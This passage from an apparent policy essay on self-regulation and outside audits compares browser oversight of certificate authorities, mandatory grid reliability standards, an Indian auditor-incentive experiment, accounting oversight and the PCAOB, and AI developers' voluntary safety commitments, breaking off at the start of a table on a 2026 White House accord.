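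The logs show which certificates an authority has issued, but not whether it locks its server room, installs security updates or limits who can use its signing keys. If DigiNotar's rogue certificates had appeared in public logs, domain owners could have found them sooner, but the logs wouldn't have exposed the weak network beforehand. Only an inspection could have found that weakness, and DigiNotar's inspections apparently failed to.

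Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) says that existing audit reports give "only limited visibility" into the controls and tests behind their conclusions. For audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will require authorities that issue website certificates to also obtain a report that lists the systems covered, each control, the auditor's tests and the results, including exceptions. Customers who receive a Type 2 SOC 2 report already get much of this information. Mozilla expects to read the new reports mainly when it investigates an incident or considers an application, so they may do more to explain failures than to prevent them.

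### Why expulsion hurts, and who decides

A website buys a certificate so that visitors can reach the site without a warning. If a major browser rejects an authority's certificates, the authority has almost nothing left to sell to websites. The penalty in the deterrence condition is therefore close to the value of the authority's whole business, and the logs raise the chance of detecting any fault that is visible in a certificate.

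Browser makers can also carry out the threat with tolerable disruption. Visa kept Heartland running because cutting it off would have stopped payments at many innocent businesses. A website can replace its certificate far more easily than a merchant can replace its processor, and browsers usually keep accepting old certificates for a while. Still, Google warned WoSign's customers, who had done nothing wrong, that their existing certificates might stop working in Chrome 56.

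Google makes the most widely used browser and also runs a certificate authority, Google Trust Services, so it can expel its own competitors. Its standard leaves plenty of room for judgement. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), an authority must bring Chrome's users benefits that exceed the risk of trusting it. An authority can publicly dispute Google's assessment, but Google makes the final decision.

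Google's latest change shows how far this power extends. In December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. This gave authorities a little more than three months to change their keys. No authority had misbehaved, and the change is part of an effort to move websites to stronger cryptography. In November, authorities had used P-256 keys to sign 27.5% of new certificates (173.2 million of 629.3 million), according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

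Google Trust Services was among the largest issuers affected, so Google does not seem to have designed the rule to favour its own authority. But a company that runs both a browser and a certificate authority can prepare its authority for a deadline before competitors hear about it, and it may have information that they lack. Shortly beforehand, the US National Security Agency had said that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Mozilla said nobody had shared those findings with it.

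Public investigations and competition between browsers limit the danger that a browser will abuse its power to expel certificate authorities. Google published its reasons for expelling WoSign and Entrust, outsiders could check much of the evidence, and Apple and Mozilla reached similar decisions. A browser that blocked sites without good reason would also risk losing users to its rivals.

An authority's size may be a harder problem. Let's Encrypt, a free authority, issues most of the certificates that confirm only who controls a domain (Grindal, 2024). Free certificates make it easier for websites to leave an expelled authority. But if Let's Encrypt broke the rules, the browser makers would have to replace the supplier that most of those websites use, and they might hesitate, as Visa did with Heartland.

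## The power grid: voluntary standards that became law

For 39 years, North American electric utilities ran a private body that set reliability standards but could not punish companies for breaking them. In 2007 that body gained the power to fine American companies under federal law. The industry's engineers still write the standards, and much of the organisation stayed the same, so the grid comes closer than the other industries to showing what legal force adds to self-regulation.

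### From the 1965 blackout to voluntary fines

On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut off power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. A bill in Congress to create a coordinating council failed, but the utilities founded their own, the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), in June 1968. According to NERC's *Milestones*, the bill prompted the industry to do so.

Utilities had a stronger reason than shared reputation to care how other utilities operated, because their lines form one connected network and a fault at one company can cut off its neighbours' customers within minutes. NERC's central operating rule required each company to run its part of the network so that the loss of any single line or generator would not set off a chain of failures. Compliance depended on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

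NERC itself came to doubt that this was enough. In 1992 its trustees declared that compliance should be mandatory, though they had no authority to require it. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards. Price competition was making it more tempting to shirk, and in 1997 an Energy Department task force and a panel appointed by NERC both concluded that the increasingly competitive electricity market needed enforceable rules, and that this would take an act of Congress.

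### The blackout of August 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the power failed across parts of eight American states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start of the failure to FirstEnergy, the Ohio company that also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

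At 2:14 p.m. the software that warned FirstEnergy's operators of trouble on the network stopped working properly, and they did not realise this for almost an hour and a half. Meanwhile the company began losing high-voltage lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which was supposed to monitor the wider region, also lacked a full view of the grid. One of its engineers had turned off the automatic updates of a program that estimates the state of the grid to correct an error, then went to lunch without turning them back on.

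NERC's investigators found seven violations of its standards. FirstEnergy committed four of them. It failed to return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line, did not warn its neighbours, did not use its analysis tools, and had monitoring equipment that could not alert its operators properly. The other three involved MISO and PJM, the coordinator for a neighbouring region. MISO relied on out-of-date data and did not alert other coordinators, and the two had no joint procedure for handling a problem near their common border.

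Just after the blackout, NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said that either somebody had broken the rules or the industry did not have the right ones (ENR, *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*). Both turned out to be true. One gap in the rules was that NERC's standards did not define what companies had to do about trees, so even if NERC had been able to fine FirstEnergy, it would have found it hard to use that power against one of the blackout's main causes.

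Audits had not made up for these weaknesses. NERC had audited MISO's and PJM's reliability plans in November and December 2002, and some of the auditors' recommendations were still outstanding when the Task Force reported in 2004. Audits of the companies that ran the grid were irregular and incomplete, and companies that did badly had no duty to fix the problems found. The Task Force blamed the utilities at least as much as it blamed NERC, because the utilities drafted the standards, voted on them and decided how far to support the audits.

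The first of its 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. It thought that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". Ontario had made NERC's standards mandatory in May 2002, but this could not protect it from a failure that began in Ohio.

### What changed in 2007

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 authorised a single organisation to develop and enforce reliability standards under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates electricity transmission between states. NERC applied for the role, and FERC certified it in July 2006. FERC approved 83 of NERC's 102 proposed standards as the first enforceable set. Compliance became mandatory on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The maximum has since been raised for inflation.

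NERC proposes standards, but they bind American companies only once FERC approves them. NERC delegated monitoring and enforcement to eight regional bodies, which it oversees. In the terms used earlier, this is state-backed enforcement, although private staff do most of the work. A utility can ask FERC to review a penalty, but it can no longer escape the standards by leaving an association.

Shortly before the change, NERC's head, Rick Sergel, said that voluntary guidelines had "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough", according to ElectricNet (2007). After the blackout, however, NERC also rewrote its policies as 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005, more than two years before anyone could be fined under federal law. If utilities behaved better after 2007, clearer rules may explain part of the improvement, so the case does not perfectly isolate the effect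 of legal force.

### Audits, self-reports and settlements

The regional bodies audit companies on a schedule and make spot checks. Companies are expected to report their own violations within three months of discovering them, according to Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019), and a late report can increase the penalty. A company must correct the violation, usually under a mitigation plan. Most disputes over serious violations end in a settlement, which a committee of NERC's board approves before NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC.

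Not every violation leads to a fine. NERC uses simplified procedures for low-risk cases, and RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* lists one settlement in which the Texas company Luminant paid nothing and another in which Entergy agreed to pay $1.25 million. The regional body had alleged that Entergy's staff ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to some customers losing power.

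An upcoming audit can lead a company to find and report its own violations. In one case that NERC (2019) settled, the company had reported all ten violations itself, but had found them while preparing for an audit. Counting only the violations that auditors discover would therefore understate how much audits achieve.

Actual penalties are far below the maximum. In 2019 NERC proposed to fine an unnamed company $356,000 for failing to physically protect computer equipment over 13 months. Crowell's *Delayed Self-Report and Poor Internal Controls Lead to Greater Penalties* (2019) explains that the company got no credit for reporting the violation because it had waited too long. At $1 million a day, the maximum for 13 months would be about $395 million. The proposed fine was less than 0.1% of that, or about $900 a day. Past settlements are therefore a better guide than the statutory maximum for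 a company deciding how much to spend on compliance.

### The $10 million settlement

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards date from 2008 and cover the grid's physical security and cybersecurity. For example, they require companies to restrict who can enter substations and control rooms, and to protect the computers that run the network. Earl Shockley, a former NERC executive, described them as the most frequently violated reliability standards.

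On 25 January 2019 NERC filed a settlement in which a group of utilities agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. The previous record CIP penalty was $2.7 million, against Pacific Gas and Electric. The company had left sensitive grid data on the public internet for ten weeks in 2016, until an outside security researcher told it about the exposure.

Sobczak (2019) reported in *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* that the violations spanned four years, mostly from 2015 to 2018, and that the companies had still not fixed some of them. The companies had reported most of the violations themselves, but auditors found more than a dozen others. In one case, a manager dismissed an employee without telling the IT staff, and the former employee still had access to a sensitive system for three days. In another, three technicians connected ordinary company laptops to protective equipment.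 They overlooked labels on the laptops that prohibited this, and a dedicated laptop was available at the site.

Most of the violations were moderate and 13 were serious, according to SecurityWeek. None had caused a power cut, but NERC judged that together they posed a serious risk to the grid. An auditor who considered each lapse separately might have dismissed many as minor, but the number of lapses showed that managers were not in control of security.

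NERC blamed a lack of management engagement and accountability. Besides paying the fine, the companies agreed to involve senior leaders more closely, create a central department to oversee compliance, and hold annual drills. *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified the group as Duke Energy, citing industry sources. The new obligations may matter more than the fine, which was equal to about $1.40 for each of Duke's more than 7 million electricity customers. Duke could easily have saved more than that by neglecting security work for four years.

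### The dispute over naming violators

NERC withheld the company's name because attackers might exploit weaknesses the company had not yet fixed. Duke would not comment. Sobczak and Behr said they published the name because industry sources credited Duke with improving its security.

Several advocacy groups and members of the public asked to intervene in the case. On 29 August 2019 FERC let the penalty stand and refused the requests, because its rules allow outsiders to intervene only after the company seeks a review or FERC starts one. Commissioner Richard Glick agreed with the refusal but argued that companies with many significant violations should be named, so that managers would act to avoid the publicity as well as the fine.

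Two days earlier, staff at FERC and NERC had proposed a compromise in a white paper. Future notices would usually name the company but leave out details that could help an attacker. Five industry groups, including the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, objected that transparency "also can benefit malicious actors", as Utility Dive reported. In September 2020, the staff reversed their position and decided to treat the filings as entirely confidential, and NERC stopped posting even redacted versions.

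Thomas Popik, chairman of the Foundation for Resilient Societies, replied that foreign adversaries already knew the grid's weaknesses, according to S&P Global (2020). He may be right about the most capable governments, but a detailed notice could still help a less capable attacker. That risk is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold a company's name after it has repaired the faults. FERC staff had released some names when they judged it safe.

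The decision left the public with less information than before the dispute. In 2019, people could at least read 765 pages of redacted notices and company responses in the Duke case. Now investors and customers cannot put pressure on a violator beyond the fine, and researchers cannot easily check whether penalties change a company's conduct. Michael Mabee, a private citizen who had requested the names of violators, sued FERC in 2019. The agency was still contesting the case in March 2024, when it filed its *Defendant's Memorandum in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024).

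### Whether the grid became safer

Large blackouts are so rare that counting them is a weak test of whether mandatory standards work. Between 1965 and mid-2007, North America had two blackouts that affected at least 30 million people, or about one every 21 years. At that rate, the chance of having none from mid-2007 to the end of 2026 would be about 40% even if the standards had no effect. Smaller failures would provide a better test, but they also depend on weather, new equipment and changes in how companies generate power.

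The standards' effect on security is also hard to judge. As of early 2019, hackers were not known to have caused a power cut in the United States, although they had cut off power to more than a quarter of a million people in Ukraine in 2015. But no such outage was known in the United States before the CIP standards either, so the lack of one since does not show that the standards prevented it.

FERC also runs some cybersecurity audits of its own. In *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), FERC staff reported on the audits of the 2025 fiscal year. Most of the companies' protections met the requirements, but some potential violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). FERC had summarised its 2023 and 2024 audits in almost the same words. This is reassuring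 about general compliance, but "most" could mean 55% or 95%. The reports also do not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any particular company improved.

Critics object that mandatory standards teach utilities to produce documents for auditors instead of protecting the grid. Even before the standards became law, the 2004 inquiry complained that they were often administrative and technical instead of aimed at results. The Duke case partly supports this objection. NERC found that compliance had become disconnected from security at the companies, and the labels on the technicians' laptops show that a written rule can fail to change what people do. But Duke's compliance programme was also in disorder, so this was not a case of perfect paperwork hiding poor security.

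The auditors can reduce this problem by watching people work. In FERC's own audits, staff read documents, interview employees at several levels, visit sites and observe equipment in operation, according to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, a summary by the security vendor Industrial Defender. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* concludes from the audits that a policy is not enough unless staff apply it consistently and can show that they do.

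The CIP standards impose stricter requirements on control centres whose failure could do more damage. In one of the 2025 lessons, FERC's staff advised companies to count small, scattered power sources, such as solar panels and batteries, when they rate their control centres. A company that leaves them out could rate a control centre too low and then comply fully with requirements that are too weak for it.

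## Who pays and who checks the auditor

An electric utility cannot dismiss the regional body that audits it. Most of the other auditors described so far work under the auditee-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Chemical companies hire the firms that certify them, certificate authorities hire the accountants who report on them to browser makers, and technology companies hire the accountants who write their SOC 2 reports.

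The deterrence condition set out earlier applies to auditors too. Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of $100,000 a year from a client, expects to keep it for another ten years, and knows that the client will leave after a critical report. Writing that report would cost the firm about $1 million. If a false report has a 2% chance of being exposed, the firm has a financial reason to be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $50 million. A large firm with a valuable reputation may have that much to lose, but a small one does not.

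Auditors can be biased without intending to be. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research arguing that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. It also reports a two-year randomised experiment in which some auditors stopped depending on the companies they audited.

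### An experiment with 473 factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

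Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. The board certified the auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

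The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for these audits. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned an auditor to each treatment plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks. If an auditor invented readings on ten visits, and each visit had an independent 20% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check was 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

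In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In late 2010, the team repeated measurements at plants in both groups without telling auditors that control plants might be included. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, across all pollutants measured.

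| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. They reported airborne dust and soot at between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of control plants, but repeat measurements showed only 19% in that range. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to flatter clients would have no reason to hide a very low reading, so some auditors were probably making up safe-looking numbers instead of measuring.

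Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups in 2010. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect. This evidence is weaker than the rest because every treatment plant moved to the new payments at the same time.

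### The regulator behind the audits

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Air pollution showed no clear change, but water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre. This is twice the legal limit of 30, which is possible because some plants were discharging far more than the law allowed.

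Several very dirty control plants account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the overall reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Plants far above the limit reduced their pollution, but few became compliant.

The regulator's penalties help explain why. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over the limit. An accurate audit therefore exposed an extreme polluter to a much greater risk of these penalties than a moderate one. The threat was familiar, since about one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the experiment.

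A court and a regulator backed the audits in both groups. The court had created the scheme, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Industry later asked the court to abolish the scheme because the board did not follow up on the reports, but the court refused. Auditors in the control group misreported despite this legal backing. The experiment shows that changing who chooses, pays and checks auditors can make their reports much more accurate. It can't show whether plants would have cut pollution if no agency could punish them, though the penalty pattern suggests that most would not have.

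The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as collusion between the auditors and the people who check them.

### Doubling government inspections

At about the same time, the same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat that increased the government's own inspections instead of changing the audits. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, and that compliance rose only slightly.

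In the working-paper version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) report that the board became more than twice as likely to cite the plants that received extra visits. But it was no more likely to identify plants emitting five times the legal limit, which had the most to fear from it. Doubling the chance of detection does little to deter a plant when the likely penalty is a letter or a citation that costs it almost nothing.

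Plants in this experiment still faced some penalties, and the researchers blame the result on poor targeting. When the board chose where to inspect, it visited half the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from simulations that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the board had poor information about which plants were dirty. The two experiments complement each other because honest private audits could supply that information, helping an agency with limited staff decide where to send its inspectors.

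### Accountants reviewing accountants

American accountants had already tried having auditors check one another. In the mid-1970s several large bankruptcies and reports of corporate bribery abroad led Congress to consider regulating auditors. In 1977 the profession's association, the AICPA, set up a section for firms that audited public companies. According to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), another accounting firm reviewed each member's quality controls, normally every three years, and a Public Oversight Board of non-practitioners monitored the programme.

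The association could require a firm to correct faults and could suspend or expel an accountant from membership, but it could not compel anyone to produce documents or testify. Its ethics staff usually waited two to three years for lawsuits and government investigations to finish, partly because they could not keep their own files confidential. They took another 18 months on average after that, so a case could last about four years. Only state boards of accountancy could revoke an accountant's licence.

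An expert panel that examined the system in 2000 found the quality-control standards so general that firms with weaker practices could still pass. The panel wanted reviewers to treat the oversight board, rather than the firm under review, as their client, but the association refused.

The oversight board also depended on the firms for money. In December 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the board to check whether large audit firms were complying with the rules on independence from their clients. Weeks later the SEC disclosed that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of these rules. In May 2000 the association's section for public-company auditors, whose members' dues funded the board, refused to pay for the reviews. According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the large firms later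 agreed to more limited reviews, but by January 2002 they had still not handed over the documents the board needed. The board had also learned that the SEC was planning a replacement without consulting it, and it then voted to disband.

### Andersen's clean review

Enron, an energy-trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $1 million a week in audit and consulting fees, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001).

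Deloitte & Touche, a competitor, was already doing Andersen's regular peer review when Enron's troubles became public. It then extended the review to Andersen's Houston office, and the oversight board sent staff to observe. The reviewers also looked at matters connected with Enron's accounts, including Andersen's guidance and training on special purpose entities, the separate companies Enron had used to keep debts off its books.

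Deloitte nevertheless gave Andersen a clean opinion. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reported, citing Andersen, that the review covered 240 audits for the year to August 2001 and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) noted that Deloitte did criticise some of Andersen's record-keeping and its communication with clients' audit committees.

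A firm can receive a clean opinion on its quality controls and still conduct unsound audits, just as a chemical company can be certified and still have high emissions. Andersen could have had adequate written procedures that its Enron team failed to follow. But other evidence suggests that reviewers were often too lenient. CNN (2002), citing a Wall Street Journal report on a draft by SEC staff, said that reviews among the five largest firms often found major mistakes that the final assessments ignored. Each firm could expect a rival to review it in turn, which gave it a reason to be lenient.

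Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August 2002. A jury had convicted it of obstructing justice, though the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the PCAOB

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain consulting services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems, to the companies they audit. A company could therefore no longer use these contracts to reward a lenient auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies and brokers, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or suspend them. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

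Public companies and brokers must fund the PCAOB through fees, so audit firms can't stop an investigation by withholding dues. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). The old oversight board had a budget cap of $5.2 million, about one-seventieth as much without adjusting for inflation, although it did not conduct most of the reviews itself.

Under the act, a public company still pays its auditor, but a committee of its board, instead of its managers, chooses the firm. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

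PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. They regularly find audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Inspectors favour riskier audits, so serious faults are more common in the audits they inspect than in audits generally. The share of inspected audits with serious faults can also change from year to year because inspectors choose different audits.

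The inspection reports do reach the people who hire auditors. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they described the reports as an important consideration, especially for following an auditor's record over time and comparing auditors (Mondaq, *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*). A committee can use this information to find either a strict auditor or a lenient one.

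It is harder to tell whether inspections improve audits, because the PCAOB can inspect almost every firm that audits American public companies, leaving few others for comparison. Foreign firms are the most useful comparison, since some governments, including China's for many years, kept PCAOB inspectors out. Economists have tended to find that foreign auditors open to PCAOB inspection gave more warnings about failing clients and weak financial controls than those that were not. This suggests that inspections help but doesn't prove it, because countries that admit inspectors may also have stricter auditors for other reasons.

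### A weaker PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The provision did not survive in the Senate, but the PCAOB now has less money and new leaders. The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% and the pay of the board's chair by 52%. In January 2026 it appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the accounting firm EY (SEC 2026). He knows how audits work, just as INPO's evaluators know nuclear plants, but EY is one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects.

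PCAOB enforcement actions fell in 2025. In March 2026 the SEC advertised jobs in a new enforcement group that will investigate auditors. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer against auditors, though the SEC has not said so. The law requires the PCAOB to keep a case confidential until a settlement or final decision. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said that firms drag out cases to delay publicity for years. The accountants' association, by contrast, postponed its cases because it could not keep them confidential.

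The new board has also asked for comments on how inspections and their public reports should change (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). Logothetis told staff to prepare a separate request for comments on a delayed quality-control standard, and that request was expected to ask which of the standard's requirements might be unnecessary. In June Logothetis outlined plans to revamp the inspection programme (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). By 1 October the board had revised its agendas for standards, research and rules after a public comment period (Hagy, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 2026). Inspections that concentrate on a firm's quality controls could find the causes of bad audits sooner, but they could also repeat the weakness of peer review if inspectors examine fewer actual audits.

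### Comparing the remedies

Assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because a company cannot dismiss an auditor it did not choose. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that this can work, but only in combination with the other changes. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fees and kept inventing readings. Even with those checks, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business if plants had chosen them.

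The method would need adjusting for complicated companies, because an environmental auditor can measure a chimney in a day, while a financial or security auditor may need months to understand a new client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Somebody must also have the authority to assign auditors and collect the fees. A browser maker or card network could do this by contract, and a government by law. A trade association could too, but its members could cut off the funding, as the accountants did in 2000.

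Rotating auditors is easier to introduce, and the Public Oversight Board recommended doing so every seven years. Rotation limits how much future income an auditor can lose by offending one client. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting before the experiment, probably because an auditor leaving one plant still needed to attract other plants as clients. Rotation also forces each new auditor to learn the company from the beginning.

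Repeating an auditor's measurements can expose fabrication that a review of the auditor's file might miss. The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again, so they could tell when an auditor had invented a number. A PCAOB inspector mostly examines the auditor's file, which can convincingly describe work that nobody did. For a security audit, the closest equivalent to the Gujarat method would be for a second team to test a sample of the same controls, soon after the first and without warning.

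Liability could make auditors more careful if the people harmed by a bad report could sue. The banks that sued Target's security assessor withdrew their suit before a court ruled, so the case did not establish whether they could sue. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and under the accounting profession's old system of disciplining its members, they delayed discipline by years.

Accreditation keeps out people without the necessary skills, but it does little to change auditors' incentives. The auditors in Gujarat were certified, and Andersen was licensed and had a clean peer review. Accreditation is more useful when someone is willing to withdraw it, as Mozilla in effect did when it stopped accepting reports from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office.

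Even without reform, reputation gives auditors some reason to be honest. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat's ordinary market. They expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate, but Andersen was in such a market, as one of five dominant firms.

### Who oversees SOC 2 auditors

The PCAOB's authority covers audits of public companies and brokers, but not SOC 2 reports, even when the same accounting firm writes them. The AICPA sets the standards for these reports, but it can discipline only its own members and has to leave other cases to the state boards of accountancy, as its response to the allegations about a compliance vendor showed.

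Oversight of SOC 2 auditors therefore looks more like oversight of accountants before 2002 than like oversight of public-company auditors today. The state boards have real legal power, but GAO reported in 2002 that some couldn't use it well because they had too little money and too few ways to investigate complaints. No organization appears to publish inspection findings that customers could use to compare SOC 2 auditors, as audit committees can for public-company auditors. It is unclear how many SOC 2 reports are unreliable, since nobody appears to have repeated a random sample of the auditors' tests.

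Customers who rely on these reports could change some of this without a new law. A large bank could sign with a cloud provider only if it can approve the auditor, or it could pay another firm to repeat some of the tests. Small customers have less bargaining power, but a group of them could share the cost of repeating the tests. The provider might refuse to let a second team into its systems, so it and its customers would need to agree on access before signing the contract.

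## AI developers: the White House accord and voluntary outside audits

Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 had already made safety promises to the Biden administration. In July 2023, seven AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises, so researchers later tried to find out from public documents.

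### Scoring the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.

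The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best on this commitment, each meeting two of the three indicators. Anthropic was the only company that described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

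A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company that guards its weights well may keep quiet about its methods because the details could help a thief. Some high scores are also misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. The study has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

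Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and include a way for the public to verify them. Publishing every detail of how a developer secures its model weights would undermine that security, but an outside auditor could inspect the protections in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a trade association for safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks, and its members share information about risks.

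These six members had the six highest scores in the 2025 study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. In the chemical industry, by contrast, companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join the association. But the higher scores don't establish that the forum improves its members' conduct. The 2023 commitments suited companies that build advanced models, and some non-members did little of this. Membership also helped companies earn one of the 30 points, for taking part in a forum that shares information on risks, though this explains little of the gap.

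Wang and colleagues do not describe the forum auditing, disciplining or expelling any member, and it is unclear whether its rules would allow it to. Expulsion would be a weak threat unless customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. xAI was the only major developer still outside the forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Its owner, Elon Musk, still signed the White House accord alongside the heads of companies that had joined the forum. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the forum, did not sign.

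### What the six companies agreed to

President Trump and the companies' executives signed the accord after a lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. Besides Musk, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

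It describes four layers of controls and audits. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates for introducing the controls and audits.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
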